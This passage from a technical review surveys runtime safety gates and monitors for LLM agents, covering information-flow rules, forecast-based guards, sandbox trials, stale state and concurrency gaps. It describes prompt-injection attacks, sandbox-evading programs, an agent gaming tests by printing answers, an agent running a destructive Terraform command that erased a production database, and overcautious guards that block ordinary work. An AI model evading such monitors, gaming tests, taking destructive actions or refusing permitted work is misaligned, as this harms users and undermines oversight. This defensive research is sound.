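| FORGE, with rules about everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strictest rules blocked so much because a language model's response may depend on anything in its prompt. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, every later action is marked as possibly influenced by it, including actions the user asked for. Rules that check individual arguments are more selective. They can allow a payment after the agent has read an untrusted email if the account number came from an acceptable source.

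*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also tracks the source of each argument. Its gate derives permissions from each user's request and records the stage of the task and how often the agent has used each permission. It would allow one payment to the account named in the user's bill but block a payment to a different account or a repeat of the same payment. If a legitimate step lacks a permission, a separate language model can grant it, though that model can make mistakes. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, the rate of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 2 percentage points. That is a much smaller loss than FORGE's, but the comparison is loose because the models and the rules differ.

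FORGE's guarantee covers only the actions and events that FORGE records. An agent's program could send data through a network connection that FORGE does not monitor. A missing arrow could also make a forbidden email look harmless.

### Permissions that can only tighten

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft developed, keeps much less information than a graph. Every tool has a policy that states, among other things, the sensitivity of the data it handles, the network zones in which it may run, and whether it sends data outside the organisation. Before a session starts, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and keeps the strictest value of each setting. For sensitivity *C* and permitted zones *Z*, this means

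$$C_{\text{session}}=\max(C_0,C_1,\dots,C_n), \qquad Z_{\text{session}}=Z_1\cap Z_2\cap\dots\cap Z_n$$

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the sensitivity of the initial data. Adding a tool can raise the sensitivity or remove a zone, but never the reverse. DSCC refuses the session if no zone is left, or if confidential data and a tool that sends data outside would be in the same session.

Checking tools in pairs would not be enough. Suppose one tool is allowed to run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

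DSCC also tracks the data that the agent reads during the session. Each item has a sensitivity label, and the session's level is the highest label read so far. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then salary data, which raises the level to "confidential". When the agent then tries to upload a file to an outside service, DSCC blocks the call and ends the session.

Schneider and colleagues tested every combination of 16 policies covering 32 tools. The default mode, which requires all tools in a session to have the same sensitivity level, rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which allows different levels but still keeps sensitive data away from outbound tools, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures measure how restrictive the policies are, not how many attacks DSCC prevents or how many rejections were mistaken.

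Many rejections would probably interfere with ordinary work, because the catalogue includes the tools of a typical coding agent. In the default mode, such an agent could not read files and run shell commands in the same session, because the shell has a higher sensitivity level. In either mode, it could not combine reading files with searching the web, so it could not look up documentation while working on a program. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting such work into shorter sessions and refining policies that are too coarse.

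The DSCC paper demonstrates the runtime part in only three scenarios. Under DSCC's rules, the check at the start should have refused the salary example, because it combines a confidential database tool with an outbound upload. The runtime part matters more when an item is more sensitive than its tool's policy assumes.

Splitting work into sessions also creates a gap, because a new session starts at the lowest level unless someone specifies otherwise. If an agent copies salary data into a new file and nobody labels that file, a later session that uses only the upload tool could send the data out.

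### Work spread across sessions and agents

A running total has to be tied to whatever the rule protects, which here is the company's daily budget. If the purchasing agent makes its three $90 purchases in three separate sessions, a per-session counter never exceeds $90. The budget's total should therefore carry over from one session to the next. The totals in Amazon's gateway restart with each new session.

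An attacker can exploit the same gap by dividing a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. *Magnet* (2026) therefore keeps a running record of what each user has obtained across sessions. It links sessions by user ID and assumes that the attacker does not switch accounts. Kurady and colleagues point out that if one person has several identities, storing more history won't produce the right total, because the checker adds up the wrong events.

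With several agents, the facts needed to judge an action may be split among them. Suppose a legal agent's records show that a partnership is covered by a confidentiality agreement, and a sales agent without access to those records mentions the partner in an email to a customer. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this a context-fragmented violation, in which each action passes a check against the agent's own information, but the agents' combined information shows that it is forbidden. The email would look the same if no agreement existed, so a check that uses only the sales agent's information cannot distinguish the two cases. Unlike in the calendar example, a checker with both agents' records can detect the violation from a single run.

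*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) distinguishes a local reader, which evaluates one document or message, from a global reader, which evaluates all of them together. If one agent sends the first half of an access code and another sends the second, only the global reader has the complete code. The paper's design puts a gate in front of the agents' actions and keeps a ledger of those that took effect. It records attempts separately, so a blocked message does not count as a disclosure.

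Some designs deliberately leave this problem to other software. *Faramesh* (2026) authorises each action separately and excludes rules about the joint behaviour of several agents, because these would require a common order of events across all the agents. FORGE meets part of this requirement by delaying each decision until its graph includes every recorded event that led to the action, but this does not settle what should happen when two agents act at the same time.

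Shared state can also cause leaks. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, can serve several people through different messaging channels while using one common memory, so what one person tells it could surface in another person's conversation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes additional FORGE rules to prevent this. A checker that combines the records of every agent and user needs similar protection, because its store contains information that the agents were supposed to keep apart.

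## Predicting the consequences of an action with a simulator or a learned model

Even a complete history of an agent's actions does not show what its next action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. In one workspace it deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire version history. Neither the command nor the agent's earlier actions show which of these will happen.

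A predictive guard forecasts what an action would do before it takes effect. When the agent proposes an action, a predictor forecasts the next state and any later risks, and the guard tests the forecast against the rules. The guard then allows the action or returns it with a reason, so that the agent can propose another.

Predictors differ in how closely they match the real system. A language model predicts the result of an action without executing it, while a copy of the environment runs the real code. Nobody can copy a chemical reactor this way, so a numerical model has to simulate it instead.

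### How SafePred uses a forecast

SafePred is the language-model guard mentioned earlier that predicted the damage from changing a computer's Python version. It first turns an organisation's safety documents into a structured list of rules and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal, which is meant to catch actions that look harmless but divert the agent from its task.

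Besides forecasting the effects of a proposed action *a*, the predictor names the rules that the action would break. A fixed formula turns these violations into a risk score *r*, and the guard allows the action if

$$r(a) \le \tau$$

where *τ* is a threshold. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

SafePred's predictor makes one broad judgement about an action's long-term effect instead of simulating the future one step at a time. Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulations unreliable because the environment can change, or an attacker can intervene, at any stage.

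Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On WASP, a set of web tasks with planted instructions, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which evaluates actions without forecasting, reached 92.9% and 76.2% on the same measures. SafePred's results are strong, but they provide little evidence about foresight because the researchers classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks.

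The evidence on long-term risks comes from 44 desktop tasks in the OS-Harm benchmark. The risks include storing a password in plain text and writing a program that just prints the answers needed to pass its tests.

| Guard | Runs that obeyed the rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 of 44 | 10 of 44 |
| General safety warning in the prompt | 44 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
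| SafePred | 44 of 44 | Probably 11 of 44 |

Chen and colleagues report that SafePred completed 35% of these tasks, but that is its rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Their other figures imply a rate of 25% for these tasks. SafePred is clearly better than the warning, which made the agent safe mainly by stopping it from finishing anything. But without a guard, the agent broke the rules in only three tasks, so these tasks leave almost no room to measure an improvement. Chen and colleagues also note that current benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

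SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the time. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and they largely determine its cost. A smaller predictor was trained on about 1,400 forecasts by larger models, using examples from the OS-Harm benchmark. It kept 94% of all runs on that same benchmark within the rules, compared with 87% without a guard, and barely changed the completion rate. *DreamGuard* (2026) tries to reduce the computation further by replacing the language model's look-ahead with a small recurrent network, which updates a compact estimate of risk after each step.

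### Do the forecasts cause the improvement?

SafePred combines a forecast, a gate and written advice, so its results do not show which of them helps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these parts separately, using SafePred-style forecasts, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

They ran four agent models in two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with limits on which tools, records and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without forecasts, with an optional forecasting tool, and with a gate that required a forecast and returned risky actions for revision. The table gives the results in that order.

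| Agent model | Office: safety score | Office: completion score | Household: tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0%, 24.2%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4%, 20.0%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3%, 28.9%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5%, 22.0%, 26.0% |

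Relying more on forecasts does not always improve safety. In the office tasks, optional forecasts lowered the safety scores of two models, while the gate raised the scores of all four. In the household tasks, the gate helped Gemini but appears to have hurt GLM. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since GPT-5.6-Terra's result in the household tasks fell by 5.5 points even though it never consulted the optional tool.

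Agents often reacted to optional forecasts without becoming safer. They consulted the tool in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and then changed their next action about nine times out of ten. But recorded corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

The gate also used about 850,000 tokens per office task, 6.3 times as many as an agent without forecasts. In the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many. Most of the extra tokens came from repeated forecasts, repeated copies of the history and revised actions.

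### Forecasting several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs. Each predictor received the situation and a proposed action, and had to judge whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The later action could be as late as the sixth in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks.

Predictors often had fairly high overall accuracy even when they missed many of the risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 90% accurate but has a recall of zero. Several predictors had much lower recall beyond the first action, although the decline was not steady for every model.

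Predicting step by step did not solve the problem. With the full rules available, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate at the sixth action when it predicted step by step than when it judged directly, but it found fewer of the risks.

The test is hard partly because it requires predicting both what the agent will do next and how the environment will respond. Prediction is easier for the water-tank detectors described earlier, because they receive the controller's actual command and predict one reading ahead.

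### What happened when the forecasts were wrong

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts behind the gate to test whether agents used the forecasts' content. The table gives office results for Qwen3.5-27B.

| What the gate and the agent received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Real verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
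| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The inverted forecasts produced the highest safety score, but the agent finished almost no work. The gate returned actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Because most actions are safe, it would have stopped most of the agent's work, leaving the agent few chances to break a rule. A useless guard could therefore look excellent if its safety score is reported without a completion score.

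The test with unrelated explanations shows that the safety gain did not depend on the explanation, but the gain may well have depended on the forecast. The agent read sentences such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, while the gate still received the predictor's real verdict. The real explanation seems to have helped the agent find an acceptable alternative, because completion fell by more than ten points without it.

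### Why a trial run did not prevent later violations

In the last row of the table, the gate ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, instead of predicting its result. It then applied the available safety checks to the outcome. This removed most of the guesswork about the next state, but the agent was no safer than with ordinary forecasts.

One reason is that a trial covers a single action, and an action that passes can still cause trouble in combination with later ones, as in the composition failures described earlier. *SetupX* (2026), a system for agents that install software projects, is designed to handle this problem. An agent may install a package that fixes an error when tested but creates a conflict that appears several steps later. SetupX therefore keeps a stack of snapshots, so the agent can return to a point before the faulty fix instead of undoing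 only the latest command.

Zhao and colleagues also emphasise that agents do not carry a warning over into their later decisions. In one household run with the gate, the agent tried a precaution before pouring water, but the environment did not support it and the agent poured the water anyway. When forecasts were optional, an agent in an office task took a zero-risk forecast as confirmation and published a document without checking it further.

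The sandbox's safety checks may also have missed some of the violations that counted towards the final score. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed.

### Imagined effects compared with observed effects

Some designs fall between predicting a result and running the action. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) simulates software environments this way. A language model predicts the changes an action would make, and a program applies them to a copy of the current state and rejects any that have the wrong format or break the state's constraints. A prediction can pass these checks and still be wrong. In the Makefile example, a prediction that only the build folder will disappear breaks no constraint, even if the command would delete the source code.

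Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and then runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off. It records the results in a short report that lists the files that changed, the credentials that the command read, its output and any attempted connections. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the workspace keeps the new state. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

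Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command. The same language model acted as approver with each of three kinds of information.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
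| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Showing the approver predicted effects prevented about as much harm as showing it observed effects, with a difference of only four tasks. But the approver blocked 63 harmless tasks when it saw predicted effects, compared with one when it saw observed effects. The predictions left it uncertain about what the tool would do, so it blocked dangerous and harmless versions alike.

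Running the command in the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one, and the approver took about three seconds more.

On SABER, a broader set of 682 coding tasks, Caper also reduced the harm rate from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, and the agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user.

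These results look much better than the sandbox result of Zhao and colleagues, probably because the tests differ. In the 102 tool tasks, a single command causes all the damage and visibly changes a file. Violations in the office tasks also include using the wrong records and sending information to the wrong place, which may not leave such a clear trace. Caper also keeps the state it inspected, whereas the sandbox of Zhao and colleagues was separate, so an approved action had to run again in the live environment, where it could behave differently.

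### What a copy leaves out

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes only inside the sandbox, so it cannot recall an email that a command sent during its trial. Caper therefore disables the network and reports any attempted connection, but this means the trial cannot show how a remote service would have responded. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and do no harm there, or delay the damage until a later run. Neither benchmark included such an attack.

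The copy also has to be consistent. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if the system restores only a sandbox's files, a running program may continue with file contents in its memory that no longer exist on the disk. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote state. In its example, an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, so a rollback has to remove both the file and the database entry.

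A simulator that undoes a trial action may also need to reset its source of randomness. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for agents, tries each action, checks the result and then keeps or discards it. After discarding an attempt, it also resets the source of random measurement noise so that the attempt does not affect later readings.

### Testing proposed plant actions on a numerical model

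An agent that controls a physical plant has to try out its actions on a numerical model. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that proposes actions with a forecasting model that tests them. The forecasting model, Google's TimesFM, predicts a tank's water level over the next 24 readings. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 millimetres, the language model proposes three ways of draining the tank, each with a rate and a duration. The system estimates how each would affect the water level and chooses the one with the lowest peak.

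The estimate is much simpler than a model of the plant. If *ŷ*<sub>t</sub> is the forecast level at step *t* (counting from zero), *μ* the change in level per step and *d* the duration, the adjusted forecast is

$$\hat{y}'_t = \hat{y}_t + \mu \cdot \min(t+1,\ d)$$

Suppose the forecast level is 1,040 millimetres at every step, and the language model proposes a drain of 50 millimetres per step for 20 steps. The adjusted level is 990 millimetres after one step and 540 after ten. The recording has about one reading a second, so the level would fall half a metre in about ten seconds.

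Under this formula, draining lowers the forecast and filling raises it, whatever TimesFM predicts. The test can therefore reject proposals to add water to an overfull tank, which the language model sometimes made, according to Gopali and colleagues. A check that *μ* is negative would also reject them, and their system includes one. The formula cannot be used to detect a stuck valve or to predict that draining one tank would flood the next.

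Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials on recordings from the SWaT treatment plant with artificial disturbances added. They report that the system prevented five of eight predicted overflows when TimesFM made the forecasts, four of four with an LSTM neural network and two of six with another network, a TCN. The system did not control any water in these trials, and "prevented" means that the adjusted forecast stayed below the limit. Because of this, and because the three forecasters predicted different numbers of overflows, the results are not evidence that TimesFM makes the plant safer. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the straight-line estimate and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

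*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, uses simulation to evaluate advice rather than to control a plant. It judges a proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a language model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor but propose a remedy that acts too late. It checks the evidence, the model's understanding of the hazard, its authority to act and the required procedure. It then tests the action's physical consequences over a fixed period, which the model under test cannot shorten to leave out delayed harm.

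An action that fails any of these checks gets no overall score, so a good explanation cannot make up for an unsafe result. In some cases, the right answer is to hold, verify a reading or refer the decision to someone with more authority. The first release covers a stirred reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same project. The white paper offers a reasonable way to test industrial agents but reports no results for any language model.

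### Comparing the predicted change with the actual one

A forecast remains useful after the action. Plant detectors compare each prediction with the next reading, and a software checker could do something similar. Let *P* be the set of changes it predicted and *A* the set that actually occurred. The equivalent of a residual is then

$$R = (A \setminus P) \cup (P \setminus A)$$

The first part contains unpredicted changes, and the second contains predicted changes that did not happen. Suppose an agent cancels an order and predicts that its status will become "cancelled" and that the customer will receive $40. If both changes happen but the customer's account is also closed, the residual is the closed account.

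Many tools that manage cloud infrastructure can list the servers and databases they would create, change or delete, and wait for approval before doing so. The list is a prediction, and comparing it with an inventory taken afterwards would show whether it was right.

Among agent systems, the one in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The agent works with business records, and before each tool call it predicts, field by field, what the call will change. After the run, another language model compares these predictions with what the tools returned. It uses the differences, along with other clues, to improve the agent's instructions and propose hidden rules of the software. For example, assigning a laptop to an employee might silently change its priority, so that a later transfer is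 forbidden.

The system tests each proposed rule in a fresh environment before relying on it. In one case, its first proposed rule was that the software raised the recorded cost of items above $10,000. Trials below that amount showed that the increase had a different cause. With one of the four agent models, the share of test tasks completed safely rose from 30% to 75% after this learning, though there were only 20 tasks.

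This supports learning from wrong predictions, but it does not measure how well the comparison works as an alarm. Gao and colleagues make the comparison between runs and report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for it. Comparing predictions with observable results alone also brought only limited gains. Finding effects that the tools had not reported mattered more for safety, because a tool can return "success" without reporting a side effect. The predicted and reported changes then agree, so the residual is empty even though something unexpected has happened.

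*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compares the call that the agent wrote with the call that reached the tool. Intermediate programs can drop or split an argument without causing an error. The paper's system refuses calls that it cannot deliver as written. This check would catch a damaged file name but not an unexpected effect of a correctly delivered command.

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) compares an agent's predicted state with the actual one. It first discards statements of intention, such as "I will check for a pear", because they are not predictions. If the two descriptions share no objects and imply no conflict, it counts them as a match. That default may suit learning, but it would be dangerous in a safety check, because an accidental deletion often affects something missing from the prediction.

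No one seems to have published detection or false-alarm rates for live alarms that compare the predicted and actual changes from a software agent's actions. Measuring these rates would require a checker that can distinguish the agent's changes from those that other people and programs make to the same records. The checker would also have to decide which differences matter, because one unexpected deletion can be more serious than a hundred unexpected log entries.

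A comparison in the live system also comes too late to stop the action that caused the difference. It can pause the agent before the next step, which helps if the damage is gradual or reversible. For a command that might delete the only copy of a database, the comparison has to happen in a sandbox first.

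## When the state model is wrong, incomplete or out of date

A gate applies its rule to a model of the system, such as a few database fields, a log or a forecast. If the model is wrong, the gate can apply its rule correctly and still allow a harmful action. A model of an industrial plant often goes wrong because equipment wears and sensors drift. Models of software state have other weaknesses, which need different remedies.

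### The missing Terraform state file

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the real resources it manages in a state file. That file was missing, which led to the loss of a live system, as Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

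Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. He had also added the new website to his course platform's Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Without the state file, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

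Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could use it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the current one. The agent then proposed the command `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to clean up, and Grigorev did not stop it. Because the old file listed the live course platform, the command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automated snapshots disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

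Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips requests for permission. But the missing file explains only why there were duplicates. By the time of the deletion, Terraform had a state file again, and the resources listed in it existed. Grigorev's mistake was to assume the command would delete only the duplicates.

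A gate could have listed the resources the command would delete, checked Amazon's records for when each was created, and blocked the command if any was older than that evening's work. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. He also now runs every destructive command himself.

### Facts that no tool reports

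Some rules depend on facts that the gate's model lacks. For example, the airline database described earlier does not record whether a customer is ill.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a check omits relevant facts. The study used 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. A gate tested a list of required facts in the same database command that made the change. It allowed no unsafe changes when the list covered every relevant fact. The study then added five hazards that the list did not cover, such as an expired approval for a role, or another program starting to use a file just before the agent deletes it. The gate let all five through in all 20 trials.

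They also removed conditions from the list one at a time. Without the condition about policy, 8.0% of decisions led to an unsafe change. Without the condition about data integrity, none did, because the check for duplicate actions happened to catch the same cases. A missing condition like this can go unnoticed until someone changes the other check.

The remedy is to list the facts each rule needs and the tool that reports each fact. If no tool reports a fact, developers can add a lookup, ask a person to confirm it, or replace the rule with a stricter one that doesn't need it.

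### Effects missing from the tool's description

A call can also change more than the model predicts. Grigorev did not expect the snapshots to disappear with the database. A gate built on the same assumption would have counted them as surviving backups and might have allowed the deletion.

To find such effects, developers can run each tool in a test account and compare full inventories from before and after the call. They need to include resources the call did not mention, and repeat the test when the tool changes. They can also limit the tool's permissions. If its account has no permission to delete backups, an unexpected attempt to delete one will fail.

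### Two agents and the last two copies

Even a complete model can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose a company has two copies of a database left, a replica and a snapshot, and has to keep at least one. One agent finds a reason to delete the replica, and another finds a reason to delete the snapshot.

| Time | First agent | Second agent | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Gate counts two copies and allows a deletion | | 2 |
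| 10:00:01 | | Gate counts two copies and allows a deletion | 2 |
| 10:00:02 | Deletes the replica | | 1 |
| 10:00:03 | | Deletes the snapshot | 0 |

Both counts were correct when the gates made them. If the second gate had counted after the first deletion, it would have blocked the second deletion.

Two transactions (groups of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit) can read the same data, change different parts of it, and together break a rule that neither would break alone. Database researchers call this write skew. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* gives the example of a bank that lets one jointly held account go negative as long as the combined balance of the accounts does not. In *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012), two doctors each check that two are on call and then both go off duty, leaving no one on call.

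Putting the check inside the transaction is not always enough. Under a common setting called snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. The database rejects a transaction only if another has changed the same item in the meantime. The two agents change different items, so both transactions succeed, although together they may break the rule. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) points out that this can happen even if each transaction tests the rule before it commits.

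Locking prevents the two agents from deleting both copies if each gate locks the records of both copies before counting. The second gate then has to wait for the first agent's deletion, after which it counts one copy and blocks the second deletion. Locking only the copy that the agent wants to delete would not help.

Alternatively, the database can run the transactions under serializable isolation, which guarantees the same result as running them one at a time in some order. The second transaction then fails because the data it read has changed, and when it is retried, the gate counts one copy. PostgreSQL's documentation advises ensuring that no transaction uses a weaker isolation level. Some databases don't offer serializable isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a database that supports only snapshot isolation, so its customers use locks or design their tables so that conflicting actions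 change the same row. In the deletion example, both deletions could reduce a single stored count of copies.

Zheng and colleagues tested a similar repair for the case where another program starts using the file. They first made the deletion command check whether another program had started using the file, but the command still deleted it in all 100 trials when the two programs overlapped. They then required both programs to lock the file's record first, and the command never deleted the file. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

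A database lock cannot control a deletion in an outside cloud service. The gate can instead mark a copy as "being deleted" in its own records, count only the unmarked copies, and then send the request. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) suggests reserving resources this way before calling an outside service, but leaves the design and testing to future work.

A coordinated gate was tested within one database, using 256 simultaneous requests to spend from a team budget that had room for 50 transfers. The gate let through exactly 50, while checking first and paying afterwards let through about 80. The requests came from a script, so the test measures how well the gate works, not how often real agents collide.

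*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* proves that its agent framework never ends in write skew, regardless of the order in which it processes the agents' proposals. The proof covers only declared invariants.

### When people or agents take minutes to decide

The gap between the check and the action can be much longer if a person has to approve the action. Suppose a manager approves a purchase an hour after the request, but another purchase has already used up the budget. Checking the budget again prevents overspending, but the approved purchase can't go ahead. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, designed to create such conflicts, every waiting approval failed the second check. Reserving the money when the request was made kept every approval valid, but nobody else could spend that money while the manager decided.

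Agents create a similar problem because they think for a long time between reading and writing. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an example on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together. One agent was replacing a faulty version of several services while another was creating a trial copy of one of them. The first agent had listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second had read the faulty version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy was left with the faulty version.

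Holding locks while the agents think would prevent this, but in tests on ten workloads with frequent conflicts it was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Letting them run freely and restarting any whose data had changed was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether to revise its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, but a notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for repairing a plan, but not for enforcing a rule that protects the last copy of a database. A gate for such a rule should check the state itself and hold a lock only during the check and the action.

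Stale facts can also spread through messages. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes 900 agent sessions run under three forms of coordination. In about 3% of its sessions under snapshot isolation, an agent that only read and sorted information passed on a decision that the system had never validated. The agent wrote nothing to the database, so nothing triggered a check.

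### How large the gap is in practice

Security researchers call the gap between check and use TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". Direct evidence about it in AI agents is recent and limited. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two studies of it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls and judged that 56 contained a possible gap, because a later call relied on something that an earlier one had read. These are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Merging such pairs of calls into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the office-chat tasks. An automatic detector found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions. With all their defences combined, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence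 fell from 12% to 8%.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten browser agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning. In one case, the user wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or a code expired. Three handled layout changes because they choose a button by its identity on the page rather than its position on the screen.

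Adding a warning about page changes to the prompt of one of these agents made no difference. Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor that cancels the agent's action if the page has changed since the agent read it. This prevented the error in all 14 test cases, each run ten times. The monitor cut the time between the last look at the page and the action from roughly ten seconds to 0.13 seconds, but some gap remains because browsers can't check and click in one step. The monitor can also stop the agent when only an advertisement has changed.

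Zheng and colleagues compared ways to avoid such unnecessary stops. Suppose an agent is about to publish a validated data snapshot when someone adds an audit note to its record. The note changes the record's version number but not the snapshot's validity. A gate can block publication if anything in the system has changed, block it if this record's version has changed, or recheck the facts required for publication.

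| What the gate tests | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the required facts still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three prevented every unsafe change that the list of facts covered. With a separate check before the change, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe change when the researchers deliberately altered the record between the two steps. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% did, because the gap between the steps was so short. A check just before the change therefore removes most accidental errors, and checking and acting in one step also stops an attacker who can time the change.

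### Calls with an unknown outcome

If a payment call times out, the payment may still have gone through. An agent that assumes it failed and retries could pay twice.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a wrapper that looks up the result of a tool call before retrying it. The lookup returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The wrapper retries only if the answer is "false", and waits and looks again if the answer is "unknown". Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it.

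The simulations covered two office tasks, with 25 runs per setting. With the most frequent faults, agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. The wrapper reduced both figures to 20%. Some errors are still possible because a lookup can return old data. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying worked about as well as checking and then retrying, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

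The state model also needs an entry for the call whose outcome is uncertain. For a spending cap, the safe assumption is that the payment went through. For a minimum number of backups, the safe assumption is that a deletion succeeded, or that an attempt to create a backup failed.

### Records that the agent or an outsider can change

A gate is unreliable if it relies on a record the agent can edit. For example, if an expenses agent can set a claim's status to "approved", a rule that requires approval offers no protection. An attack detector in an industrial plant has the same weakness if the attacker controls the sensor it relies on.

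A version check can fail even when the agent is not malicious. Zheng and colleagues tested one in which the agent had to supply the version number it had read. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed even though the facts had changed. Across three models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, but none did when the surrounding program stored the version number.

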